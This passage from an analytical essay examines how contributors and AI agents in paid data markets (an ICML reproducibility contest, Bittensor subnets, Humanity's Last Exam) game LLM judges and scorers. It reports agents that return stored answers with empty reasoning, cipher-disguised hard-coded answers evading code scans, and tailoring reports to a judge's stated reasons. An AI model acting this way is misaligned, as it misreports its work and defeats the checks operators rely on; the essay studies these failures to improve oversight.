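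These scores differ greatly from the results of the contest as a whole. Abid reports that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and that 266 papers were fully reproduced. The leader's logbooks contain only 171 claims with any verdict other than "verified", so the judge must have verified every claim in at least 192 of the logbooks. One participant may therefore account for most of the 266, depending on how Hugging Face counted papers on which participants disagreed. The leader may have chosen papers that were easy to test, run better experiments, or learned what the judge accepted, and the points are consistent with all three explanations.

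A separate project gives an idea of how much work thorough checking takes. SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, downloaded code, models and data for ICML 2026 papers and ran the experiments. It started with the 168 papers selected for talks and completed reproductions of 105. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), only eight of the 105 reproduced more than 80% of their claims, and the median paper reproduced 28–30%. Reproductions often failed because code did not run or files were missing.

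SAI put the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 papers at more than $100,000 each. At the median, reproducing 363 papers would cost $3.2 million, while the contest's first prize was $2,000 in credit. "Verified" in the contest therefore can't usually have meant a full reproduction in SAI's sense. This doesn't show that the leader's verdicts were wrong, because many claims, particularly in theoretical papers, can be tested without repeating all of a paper's experiments.

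### Full marks for arithmetic

Some logbooks contained checks of a paper's claims against the paper's own printed numbers. In *Reproducibility logbook*, the runner-up marked six claims about a paper on training data as settled without running the paper's data pipeline (90 GPU-hours) or its training. One claim was that a method for mixing sounds beat random mixing. The runner-up marked this claim "verified" because the differences in the paper's table "recompute exactly". This checks the paper's subtraction, but the differences would recompute even if the original experiment was faulty.

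The same approach can produce falsifications. The runner-up's *Falsification logbook* rejects all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning after a few seconds of computing, without querying a model. The paper reports a 39.7% drop in accuracy, but by its own data the drop is 39.7 percentage points, or about 60% of the starting value. This is a real error that readers would want corrected. Another claim gives a drop of 93% where the data show 90.97%. Calling this claim false is defensible if the exact number matters, but most readers would presumably take from it that accuracy collapses, which is still true.

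These are the participant's own verdicts, not the judge's. However, the runner-up got full points on all but 61 of 1,942 claims, so if logbooks like these were common, the judge must have given full points to nearly all of them.

If only successful reproductions had earned points, participants would have had a reason to find that every claim held up. Awarding equal points for both verdicts avoided this. But participants could still choose whichever verdict was easier to document, and the rules didn't deduct points for a wrong one. A participant unsure whether a claim was true would earn two points for a convincing case on either side.

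The wording of a claim can make one side much easier to argue. *Reproduction logbook* tests a claim that a training method both reduces a model's use of shortcuts and improves its reasoning. In the hardest test, the shortcut rate fell from 0.460 to 0.380 or 0.250, depending on the version. The success rate within 128 attempts also fell, from 0.428 to 0.031 or 0.007. The logbook reports the claim as falsified because its second half failed. A list that split the claim in two would have recorded one success and one failure.

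### Small tests of unrelated papers

Toy tests earned one point, which gave participants a reason to run them instead of full tests. A toy test that takes less than half as long as a full one earns more points per hour. The organisers tried to limit this by allowing toy tests only when the real setup was unavailable or infeasible, but the judge had to decide whether a test met that condition.

One participant offered the same kind of tiny test as evidence on five unrelated papers. The test had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solve five or ten problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH-500. This can't test any of the papers' subjects, which were running models on long texts, recommending AI agents to users, splitting a model's work between devices and the cloud, measuring a method for faster text generation, and training models against a deception detector.

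Accuracy ranged from 30% to 80% across the four logbooks with reported results, so the participant apparently ran the test afresh each time. The third logbook describes the results as a "proxy metric". The self-estimated scores in the five logbooks are 2, 5, 4, 5 and 2 points, 18 in total. Not every claim has an estimated point, and the fifth logbook marks one as inconclusive because testing it would require training a model.

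It is unknown whether the judge awarded any of the 18 points. Its comments on another participant's work, quoted in *Claude Code traces preview*, suggest that it probably should not have, because a mathematics quiz doesn't test even a component of these five papers. The judge gave that participant no points for a claim that the logbook had "never mentioned or tested". It gave one point for testing only a component of a method, even though it described the link to the actual claim as "asserted, not demonstrated experimentally".

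This would have been a poor way to win even if the judge had given full credit. The leader averaged 10.6 points per logbook, so the five together would have earned less than two of the leader's. The top two participants earned only 46 of their 7,668 points from toy tests. Toy credit may have attracted weak submissions lower in the rankings, but the prizes went to people who could get full marks quickly.

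### Writing for a judge that explains itself

The judge published its verdicts with reasons, and participants could revise a logbook and have it judged again. *Claude Code traces preview*, a published record of one participant's instructions to a coding agent, shows how the participant used this feedback. On 30 July, the participant's logbook on a paper about diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, had 3 out of 10 points. The instructions quote the judge's reason for each verdict and rank the claims by how many points improving them could add. The next day, the logbook had 5 points.

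By then, the participant had used the judge's responses to 16 logbooks to write rules for earning a high verdict. The rules required exact counts, a control experiment designed to fail, a table showing how error changes with scale, and a fitted trend with a confidence interval beside the paper's prediction. The error table had reportedly moved three claims from "toy" to "verified". A home-made program predicted the judge's verdicts before publication. It tended to overrate one or two claims, but it had correctly predicted the judge's "high quality" label all nine times.

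Most of these rules would also improve the work for a human reader. The judge's feedback on one test was that it used simplified data and very few steps, so the participant planned harder tests. This is the favourable case in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where real effort is a good way to raise the score. But the rules also describe a style of presentation, which an agent could imitate when reporting a weak experiment. A data contributor could build a similar predictor from any judge that gives reasons, and would then need very few paid submissions to test a new trick.

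One verdict in the record looks doubtful. The contest listed a claim that the number of steps a method needs grows at most in proportion to *d*, the dimension of the data, apart from slowly growing factors. The participant thought this misquoted the paper, which gives a bound in terms of the data's "intrinsic" dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data actually vary. The participant planned to show that the number of steps stays flat as *d* grows and to report the claim as false. But a flat count is consistent with the claim, which only sets an upper limit. For another claim in the same logbook, the participant planned to count slower growth as a success for this same reason.

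The next day's instructions say the judge ruled the first claim "falsified", worth two points. If the logbook followed the plan, the judge accepted a falsification that fails by the participant's own reasoning. The verdict might be defensible if the contest had misquoted the paper, but then the error was in the contest's list. Operators who have one model write the task and another grade the answers also risk paying for responses to a badly worded question.

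### Two verdicts on one claim

A judge that grades each submission separately can give the same claim conflicting verdicts. The recount found 405 claims, spread over 240 papers, that the contest's judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another, even though the wording was identical. GLM-5.2 judged all 6,885 records, so differences between judge models can't explain the conflicts.

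Two checks support the recount, though neither confirms the figure of 405. Under the published rules, its verdict counts give exactly the point totals it reports for the top two participants. It also lists 240 papers with conflicting verdicts, close to the 242 with conflicting results in Abid's count.

In the recount's worked example, a mathematical claim covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. One agent tested the endpoint, α = 2/3, in 60 versions of the problem and found that the claim failed there. Another agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 in three versions and found that the claim held. It also saw a miss at α = 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as falsified in the first agent's logbook and verified in the second agent's.

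The judge was instructed to assess the evidence in front of it, and each verdict was a reasonable grade for that evidence. The experiments are compatible, since the result could hold inside the range and fail at its end. But a claim about the whole range is false if it fails at one point, so if the first agent's calculation is right, the "verified" verdict is wrong about the paper. Abid describes a similar problem with experiments that stopped too soon to reach a counterexample.

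Two opposite verdicts on the same claim can't both be right, so at least 405 full-credit verdicts are wrong about a paper, even if the judge made no mistake in grading the logbooks. The true number could be higher, because several participants can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they all recompute the same table.

Of the 267 claims that the runner-up falsified, 142 had a "verified" verdict from another participant. These 142 conflicts were 35% of the total, although the runner-up had only about 5% of the logbooks. The runner-up may have looked harder for counterexamples, as the agent that tested the endpoint did, or read claims more literally. Finding out which would require examining the claims.

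A data operator can have the same problem if two contributors give opposite answers to a factual question, each with a plausible explanation. A judge that sees one answer at a time may accept both, and a model trained on the data would learn from contradictory answers. The operator could group accepted submissions by question and send only the conflicting ones to a stronger judge or an expert. For the contest, one expert spending an hour on each claim in a list of 405 would need about ten working weeks, much less time than reviewing 6,816 logbooks would take.

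### Overturned falsifications and the missing random sample

Human review confirmed some valuable findings, including a flawed theorem about robustness, code that optimised a different formula from the one its paper analysed, and an evaluation distorted by the filler tokens that pad texts to equal length. Abid reports that some of the papers' authors accepted the findings and had begun corrections. Human review also disproved some falsifications that participants had claimed, so a "falsified" verdict from the judge was not enough to establish an error in a paper.

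These cases can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate, because reviewers naturally look first at striking falsifications and at logbooks in line for a prize, which may be better or worse than the rest. They have much less reason to check ordinary "verified" verdicts, even though the judge gave the top two participants eight times as many of these as "falsified" verdicts.

A random sample would fix this. Experts could grade 100 "verified" claims, 100 "falsified" ones and 100 that earned one point or none, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they rejected 10 of the 100 "verified" claims, the true share of bad ones would probably lie between 5% and 18%. The experts could check whether the judge had graded the evidence correctly from the logbooks alone. To learn whether the papers' claims are true, they would also have to run new experiments, which could cost thousands of dollars per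 paper on SAI's figures.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues came closer to this design in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They drew 100 papers at random from another machine-learning conference and had an AI agent compare each paper with its code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. The low error rate is encouraging, but the agent wasn't competing for a prize. Also, as at MagicSchool, the researchers checked only the reported problems, so they couldn't tell how many the agent had missed.

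## Reports from paid networks in operation

The ICML contest lasted less than three weeks and offered small prizes. Some Bittensor markets have paid miners daily for months or years, and operators, miners and outside analysts have published accounts of them. Most of these writers have money or a reputation at stake, so the source of each account matters.

### Choosing a model to suit the scorer

Bittensor's Subnet 1 paid miners to answer written prompts. A miner who competed there early on, apparently before the new code that Opentensor's *The Incentivized Internet* dates to 22 January 2024, has published the scoring formula:

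score = (0.6 × RLHF + 0.4 × DPO) × diversity × relevance × safety.

The RLHF score came from a small reward model trained on human preferences, and the DPO score came from a second preference model. Relevance and safety were each 0 or 1, so an answer that failed either check scored zero. The miner's post leaves out the brackets, but without them an irrelevant answer would have kept its RLHF points. An answer with 0.5 on both preference scores and full marks elsewhere would get 0.50. Raising its RLHF score to 0.8 would increase the total by 36%, to 0.68.

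According to the miner, the RLHF scorer gave higher scores to a particular tone and wording, and could rank one model above another whose answers were just as good. Miners could train their own model on the answers marked "accepted" in the scorer's training data, or find a ready-made model that already scored well. The miner recommends doing both, and collected 1,000 prompts from the validators' logs and a large set of ready-made models.

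The miner selected among candidates as described earlier, but here the candidates were whole models, so one search helps the miner on every later prompt. Training on answers that people preferred may also have made the output better for users, but the miner chose models by their scores and did not ask users. The writer gains a reputation for skill from the story and has no obvious reason to protect the scorer's reputation.

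Macrocosmos, which later ran the market, similarly argued in *SN1, Apex* that the more complex a scoring method is, the more likely miners are to exploit it. The post was promoting Generative Adversarial Mining, described earlier, as a replacement. The market has since changed again. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex*, miners submit solutions that run in an isolated sandbox, the validator scores the measured results, and the highest scorer takes the full reward.

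### Matching tags made from the whole conversation

ReadyAI's Conversation Genome subnet pays miners to label conversations and other text with descriptive tags. Bittensor Guru's *Episode 30* credits the subnet to a company called Afterparty. *Conversation Genome Project*, a copy of the code that an outside programmer posted on GitHub, explains the scoring. The copy may differ from the code the operator runs, and it does not report how miners responded to the scoring.

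A validator first has a language model tag the full text, then splits the text into sections called windows. Each miner sees only a window, runs its own model on it and returns tags. The validator compares these with its own tags using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The score combines the average of the three best similarities with the overall mean, the median and the maximum. Miners lose points for returning too few tags or for too little overlap with the validator's.

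Miners can't raise their scores by arguing that their tags are good, because no LLM judge reads such arguments. But the scoring assumes the validator's tags are correct, so a miner who notices something the validator missed earns less for it. The table gives an invented example in which the four parts of the score have equal weight and no penalties apply.

| Five tags from a miner | Similarities | Average of top 3 | Mean | Median | Maximum | Score |
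|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that match, two correct details missing from the reference | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| The same three, plus two near-synonyms of the best one | 0.90, 0.88, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The second set scores higher although it contains less information. Embeddings often place phrases with opposite meanings close together, so "refund approved" may score well for a conversation that contained "refund denied". A miner can also gain by repeating the validator's mistakes, as in Generative Adversarial Mining.

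Miners return embeddings along with their tags. If the validator doesn't recompute the embeddings from the tags, a miner could send an embedding that matches the likely reference, along with any tags at all.

### Shopping agents that did not shop

The most detailed account of gaming comes from ORO, a company that runs a Bittensor market for AI shopping agents. A miner submits a program, and validators run it on requests such as finding a waist bag under $20 from a well-rated shop. The program searches a product catalogue and recommends an item. ORO keeps each run's trajectory (its searches, reasoning and choices) as training data. ORO's *RL environments for commerce*, which lists Y Combinator among the company's backers, offers data and environments to other developers, so ORO profits if customers trust its scoring.

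In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe writes for ORO that agents which did no shopping dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They recognised the public test requests, returned stored product numbers with only the word "Processing" as their reasoning, and scored above 90%.

At first the submitted code contained the answers in plain text. After ORO began scanning submissions for known answers and suspicious patterns, some miners hid the product numbers with a simple cipher. Others planted words from the test in their prompts to skew the results. Schilbe concluded that as long as the problems and the code were public, determined cheaters would adapt faster than the checks. This part of the account is more convincing than the success story that follows, because an operator has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

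### Hidden problems and the qualifying round

ORO then split the competition into two stages. Agents first had to qualify on public problems, usually by reaching at least 90% of the previous winner's score. Qualifiers entered a daily race on hidden problems, where stored answers to the public ones were useless. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that qualified with good scores also did well on the hidden problems, and that ORO threw out hard-coded agents during the races. The post doesn't give the number of agents in either group. Removing the hard-coded agents also makes the remaining agents' public and hidden scores look more consistent.

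ORO's *Changelog* shows that attempts to cheat continued. After the fourth race, ORO blocked a compression tool that cheating agents had used to disguise their content. It later found another kind of disguise and began automatically banning accounts for hard-coded answers.

Hard-coding was still useful because an agent had to qualify before it could win. If the bar is 50% and an agent honestly solves 45% of the problems, storing a few public answers gets it into the race, where it can compete normally and might win with a lucky draw. The prize is large. In one recent race, the top agent got about 93% and the other survivors got 7%, according to ORO's *FAQ*. ORO now decides the top place on a three-race average, which makes a lucky draw less valuable.

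Schilbe says that no agent, miner or validator had ever seen the race problems. But a later changelog entry says that problems from recent races had become much less likely to reappear, which means ORO had been reusing some of them. If miners had memorised a fifth of a race's problems, an agent that solves 55% of new problems would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 64%.

ORO's *Code Requirements* suggests what other tricks the company expects. It forbids agents from checking the clock and switching to a different program when the race starts, treating validators differently from one another, or containing a copy of the grader. Under the rules, adding unused code to another miner's agent does not make it original. These rules don't prove that anyone has tried the tricks, but the clock rule is specific enough to include the hour at which races start.

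### Can written reasoning satisfy a judge of reasoning?

ORO also added an LLM judge that read each trajectory and gave the reasoning a coefficient from 0.3 to 1.0. An agent's score was its success rate multiplied by this coefficient. An agent with a 90% success rate and the lowest coefficient would score 27%, while an honest agent with a 55% success rate and the highest coefficient would score 55%. But the first agent would score higher than the second if added text raised its coefficient to 0.62.

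Schilbe says that the judge catches "the absence of genuine thought". The judge received only text and a list of actions. Early versions apparently relied on the agent's own record, but ORO soon gave the judge a log of the calls the agent had actually made. After that, an agent that invented a search risked detection. The log still doesn't show whether the agent's stated reasons led to its choice or were written afterwards.

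The best evidence on this comes from ORO itself. In *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) inspected recent winners' code and audited one agent in detail. The audited agent was about 1,850 lines of ordinary Python that ran all the searches by fixed rules. A language model classified the request, rated possible matches and narrated the recommendation. Agents of this type beat ORO's standard agent, in which the language model chose each search, on every quality measure Bansal and colleagues had, presumably including the judge's coefficient.

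So a judge can accept reasoning written by a model that did not direct the search. These agents did find products, and a shopper may not care whether a script or a model did the searching, so the miners weren't necessarily cheating. But the scoring paid for good shopping results, while ORO needed examples of a model making decisions so that it could train a model to search by itself. These agents' trajectories were mostly useless for that. Bansal and colleagues report that such agents produced most of the market's 12,000 to 27,000 trajectories a day.

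The same paper describes the coefficient as "an LLM judgement, not a gold label". ORO's *How we use your data* makes the stronger claim that only trajectories that pass the judge enter the training data, and that these number about 20,000 a day. That is close to the total daily output reported in the paper. If both figures cover the same period, the judge was passing most of the trajectories it scored.

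ORO could test the judge directly by pairing the same searches and final product with a plain explanation, an elaborate one and a false one, then comparing the coefficients. Its published accounts include no such test. According to those accounts, the choice of judge model mattered a great deal. ORO dropped two judges because a scoring bias of about 25–29 points had made rankings depend on when a miner submitted. It used a single judge model for a time, but later entries again refer to a rotation of several.

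Bansal and colleagues propose awarding part of the score when the language model issues the search commands. Miners could meet that requirement with a script that tells the model exactly which command to repeat.

### From judging the explanation to checking the order

By late September 2026, ORO had replaced the benchmark. ORO's *Scoring* describes a score of 0 or 1 for each task, based on the agent's final order and the record of its actions, and no longer mentions a reasoning coefficient. To score 1, the agent must also follow any procedure the shopper requested, such as confirming before ordering. ORO's *Architecture* calls the agent's own output "untrusted diagnostic data".

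The company doesn't say why the coefficient disappeared, or whether the new grader uses a language model at all. After the change, a persuasive explanation no longer earns a reward by itself. An agent that claims to have asked for confirmation gets no credit unless the record contains the question. This works for shopping because the operator can define a correct order in advance, which isn't possible for an essay or a dialogue.

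Strict graders also wrongly reject honest miners' work. ORO found that its earlier grader had rejected correct products over British spellings, plurals and differently named attributes. In one test covering ten races, changing how the grader matched plurals and similar word forms reversed 75 wrong rejections. ORO doesn't say how many verdicts it tested, so the error rate can't be calculated.

### Subnet 103 and the weight of output length

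*Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* (2026), an analysis dated 2 September, claims that output length accounts for 56% of the difference between miners' payouts in another Bittensor market, although the operator's formula gives the relevant term a weight of only 14%. The unnamed author also publishes measurements of submissions alongside what the network is paying, so may be competing there or advising people who do.

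Miners on Subnet 103 submit recipes for combining adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a language model. Capcomp, the operator, confirms that all recipes draw on the same pool of 30. Programs test the resulting model on logic and coding problems, without an LLM judge, so the case is evidence about payout rules only. The analysis reconstructs the grade as

grade = 0.5 × Q + 0.4 × (C − 0.11185) / (1 − 0.11185) + 0.1 × T,

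where Q is a blend of quality measures, C is the share of problems completed and 0.11185 is the unmodified model's share. T rewards short output. It equals 3,000 divided by the number of tokens spent per completed problem, up to a maximum of 1. For the leading submission in one run, Q was 0.3077, C was 0.1563 and T was 1, which gives 0.2739, the same as the published grade.

The 56% comes from multiplying each term's weight by its standard deviation across 296 submissions, then dividing by the total. This method is sound because a term on which every submission scores the same can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. In an LLM judge's rubric, a term with a low weight can therefore contribute more to the spread in scores than one with a high weight. If accuracy has a weight of 80% but its scores differ by only 0.2 points, and style has a weight of 20% but its scores differ by 1.2, accuracy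 contributes 0.16 to the spread and style contributes 0.24.

But the 56% figure exaggerates the role of length. T depends on tokens per *completed* problem, so it also improves when a model completes more problems. In the analysis, the grade has a correlation of 0.82 with completion and −0.67 with output length, while length and completion are almost unrelated (−0.16). If all three correlations cover the same submissions, a regression on both would give standardised effects of 0.73 for completion and −0.55 for length, so length would make up 43% of their combined size. The 56% also describes the spread of grades and isn't a share of the money, because pay depends on rank, with 90% going to first place.

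A narrower finding holds despite this objection. For a typical submission, shortening the output by 10% while completing as many problems raises the grade by about 0.011. In one run, the grades of the ten paid submissions spanned only 0.0054, so a miner could overtake all of them by trimming words. According to the analysis, achieving the same gain through better problem-solving would take an estimated 1.5 percentage points more completed problems, when the typical submission completes 13.9%. An operator who wants models that use few tokens may accept that trade-off, but it is very different from what the published weights suggest.

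The gaps were also smaller than the standard error of a single submission's grade, which with 1,350 problems is about 0.007 from chance alone. Comparisons between submissions are more precise than this because all are tested on the same problems, but the ranking includes no test of whether neighbours really differ.

### Stake and miners' earnings

Lui and Sun, whose study of stake concentration came up earlier, also examined what correlates with high pay. They work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, which may benefit from criticism of Bittensor. They used 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 accounts, far more data than any other report in this section used.

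For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50–0.80 with stake, depending on the market, but only 0.10–0.30 with performance. At the top of these ranges, stake accounts for 64% of the variation in rewards and performance for 9%. Lui and Sun conclude that stake is the main driver of rewards, and propose giving performance more weight in the payout formula.

A miner's stake predicts its earnings better than Lui and Sun's performance measure does, but stake may not cause higher earnings. Lui and Sun write that rewards depend, in principle, on both stake and performance. But they describe the payout as proportional to a miner's combined scores from validators, and don't mention the miner's own stake. Successful miners may also leave their earnings in the account, in which case high rewards would cause high stake.

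The performance measure, a "trust" score, is also weak because it reflects how far validators agree about a miner, and they can agree that a miner's work is mediocre. A low correlation between trust and pay therefore doesn't show that good work goes unrewarded. Testing this would require an independent measure of quality, such as expert grades for a random sample of each miner's output.

### Estimating the gaming that nobody caught

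The accounts from Subnet 1 and ORO come from people with different interests, but they agree that miners study the scorer and adapt to it. However, operators can only report cheating they have noticed, so these accounts can't show how common gaming is.

None of these operators has published an estimate of what its checks miss, and the published counts don't provide one. ORO's front page lists 4,808,648 scored trajectories as of October 2026, but the company's accounts don't include the share of submissions it rejected for hard-coding. The analysis of Subnet 103 reports 49 submissions rejected by a check for copying, but not how many copies got through.

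Outside programmers could estimate the share of agents that pass every check despite containing hard-coded answers, because ORO releases agents' code. It publishes the top agent's code as soon as that agent takes the lead, and other agents' code after five days. If the programmers read the code of 100 randomly chosen agents that had passed every check and found no hard-coded answers, the true share would probably be below 3%.

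ORO could also estimate how many hard-coded agents it misses by comparing two ways of catching them, the code checks and a sharp drop in score between the public and hidden problems. Suppose the code checks flag 40 agents, the drop in score flags 30, and 20 are on both lists. The drop then catches half of the agents that the code checks found. If it also catches half of all hard-coded agents, there are 60, of which the two methods together found 50 and missed ten. To collect the data, ORO would have to let flagged agents race without pay. The estimate would be too low if miners who hide their answers well also avoid a drop in the race, for instance by memorising reused problems.

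## What happens to the data that pass

To estimate what its checks missed, an operator can re-examine accepted items with more time and expertise than the first check allowed. It can also train a model on the accepted items and measure what the model learns.

### Questions that had to defeat the models

The best-documented audits are of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of language models' expert knowledge that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. People wrote the questions, so the data are crowdsourced but not synthetic. But the contributors competed for money, and language models screened the submissions first.

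The makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

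Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screen. Human reviewers and the organisers then reduced these to 2,500 public questions and a private set. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but their main job was to check that questions followed the guidelines, and the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

The screen lets through hard questions, but it also lets through easy questions with wrong answer keys, because it counts a model's correct answer to them as a failure. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. Only 9,500 of the other 66,500 attempts would have passed, so a wrong key would have made a question seven times as likely to pass. The screen would therefore multiply the ratio of bad questions to good ones by seven,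 whereas the typical LLM judge described earlier lowers it by about a fifth.

Better screening models increase the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that pass. If the models had solved 98% of the sound questions, only 1,330 of those would have passed, and questions with wrong keys would have made up 72% of what the reviewers received. Ambiguous questions also pass more easily, because the models tend to fail them. A contributor who rewords a question until the models fail may have made it harder or only less clear.

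An operator can counter this by having an independent expert solve each question without seeing the key, then keeping only the questions where the two answers match. If the expert gets 80% of the sound questions right and matches a wrong key 5% of the time, the share of wrong keys falls from 27% to about 2%. This costs much more than a quick review and discards a fifth of the sound questions, presumably including many of the hardest.

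### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail the questions and to the short time reviewers spent on each one. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

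The makers' own estimate is lower, with an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions. They had students from leading American universities solve 200 sampled questions in full, removed or revised questions throughout the set with faults like those the students found, and repeated the audit on another 200. If the 15.4% comes from the second sample alone, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 21%.

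The makers found a rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is close to how they describe FutureHouse's method. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decisive old paper, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option, so an auditor who looks for proof of the answer is applying the wrong standard.

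It is fair to object to counting every disagreement as an error. But even 18% is high for a reference set, and its makers had an interest in a low figure, just as FutureHouse had one in showing that its tool worked.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They certified 668 as they stood, revised and certified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The answers to the other three quarters were not necessarily all wrong, because the 19 kinds of defect on their list include notation errors and flaws in the written explanation, and they were cautious about any field where experts could not easily settle what was correct.

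The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many defects were serious. Eight leading models scored an average of 7–10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30–40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was faulty. If scores on the other items stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of all items were faulty (using the midpoints of those ranges, 8.5 divided by 35 is 24%).

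The higher scores are weaker evidence that the new answers are right. Zhai and colleagues had models attempt each question and sometimes propose repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. Scores would also rise if a model's mistake persuaded an expert to change a correct answer key. Zhai and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer, so an operator could start an audit with the accepted items on which a strong model confidently disagrees with the key.

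HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, and uses a language model to check whether each answer matches the official one. The original HLE prompt told the judge not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, so errors in the answer key carried over into the scores.

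### Valid questions that are too easy

HLE selected questions for difficulty and let in errors. When a model writes the questions and the operator checks only that they are valid, the questions can be valid but easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared model-written versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, with the carefully crowdsourced originals. CondaQA covers negation, such as what follows from a statement that a rule does *not* apply, and DROP covers quantities, such as how many more points one team scored than another.

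The model-written items were often valid under the original guidelines and cost a fraction as much as the human-written ones, but they were easier for other language models. An LLM judge that applied the same guidelines could accept both sets at the same rate without detecting the difference in difficulty.

An operator that wants hard questions must therefore measure difficulty separately, such as by the share of models that answer correctly. But paying for questions that few models answer correctly again rewards contributors for writing wrong answer keys, so the operator also needs the independent solver. The study covers only reading tests and doesn't establish that the easier items would be worse for training. A model that fails most hard questions might learn more from easier ones.

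### How accurate must a filter be?

"Model collapse" is the decline that can occur when models train on earlier models' output. Errors accumulate, and rare kinds of text disappear. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a verifier that discards some of the bad examples can prevent this.

The simplest version of their theory concerns examples with one of two labels. Let p be the share of synthetic examples with the wrong label, φ the share of correct examples that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong examples that it keeps (its false acceptance rate). With enough data, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples approaches perfect accuracy if

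p < φ / (φ + ψ),

and fails completely if p is above that limit. The limit is the point at which correct examples stop being a majority of those kept, because (1 − p) × φ then equals p × ψ. The table applies the formula to the judges of programming feedback measured by Jain and colleagues, plus an invented stricter one.

| Filter | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Limit on bad submissions |
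|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Typical single judge | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| Veto by four of 14 judges | 95.5% | 69.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 64% |
| Invented stricter judge | 96% | 20% | 83% |

A lenient judge therefore barely changes the limit. In this model, if 60% of submissions are bad, training succeeds with the Gemini filter but fails with the typical judge or the panel.

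The theory also optimistically assumes that wrong labels are scattered at random, so the correct majority can outweigh them, but real mistakes cluster. If contributors' models and the judge share a misconception, a pool that is 84% correct overall can still contain mostly wrong answers about one drug or one clause of tax law, and the trained model will learn the misconception.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on two practical tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news articles. Performance declined on both when models trained on unfiltered output. Imperfect verifiers could prevent the decline, and a theory-based measure of verifier quality correlated strongly with the trained model's performance. Both tasks have reference answers, which open-ended dialogue lacks.

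An operator that keeps its original human-written data depends less on its judge to prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation only on new synthetic data with training it on all the data accumulated so far. In the paper's linear model, error grows without limit if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if they accumulate.

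### When filtering made little difference

Experiments on reasoning data suggest that filtering answers matters less when the model writing them is already good. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on building a training set of worked solutions. None of the many methods they tried for verifying and filtering answers improved significantly on keeping every answer. Selecting questions did help, including selecting them by a language model's rating of their difficulty.

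In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It was only 3.2% less accurate than a model trained on correct solutions. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more. The models trained in such experiments can probably do much of the mathematics already and are learning how to work through a long problem, so a solution with one slip near the end is still a good example.

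These findings are consistent with the theory. If most answers are right, the data are already below the limit, and discarding many examples can hurt as much as the cleaner answers help. The findings are also specific to reasoning, because a wrong date in a factual answer teaches the wrong date, however well the rest is written.

This weakens the case for operators paying a large premium for a correct final answer in every reasoning trace. But it doesn't justify dropping the check, because the researchers in these studies chose strong models themselves, while paid contributors could switch to cheaper ones.

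### Converging on the judge

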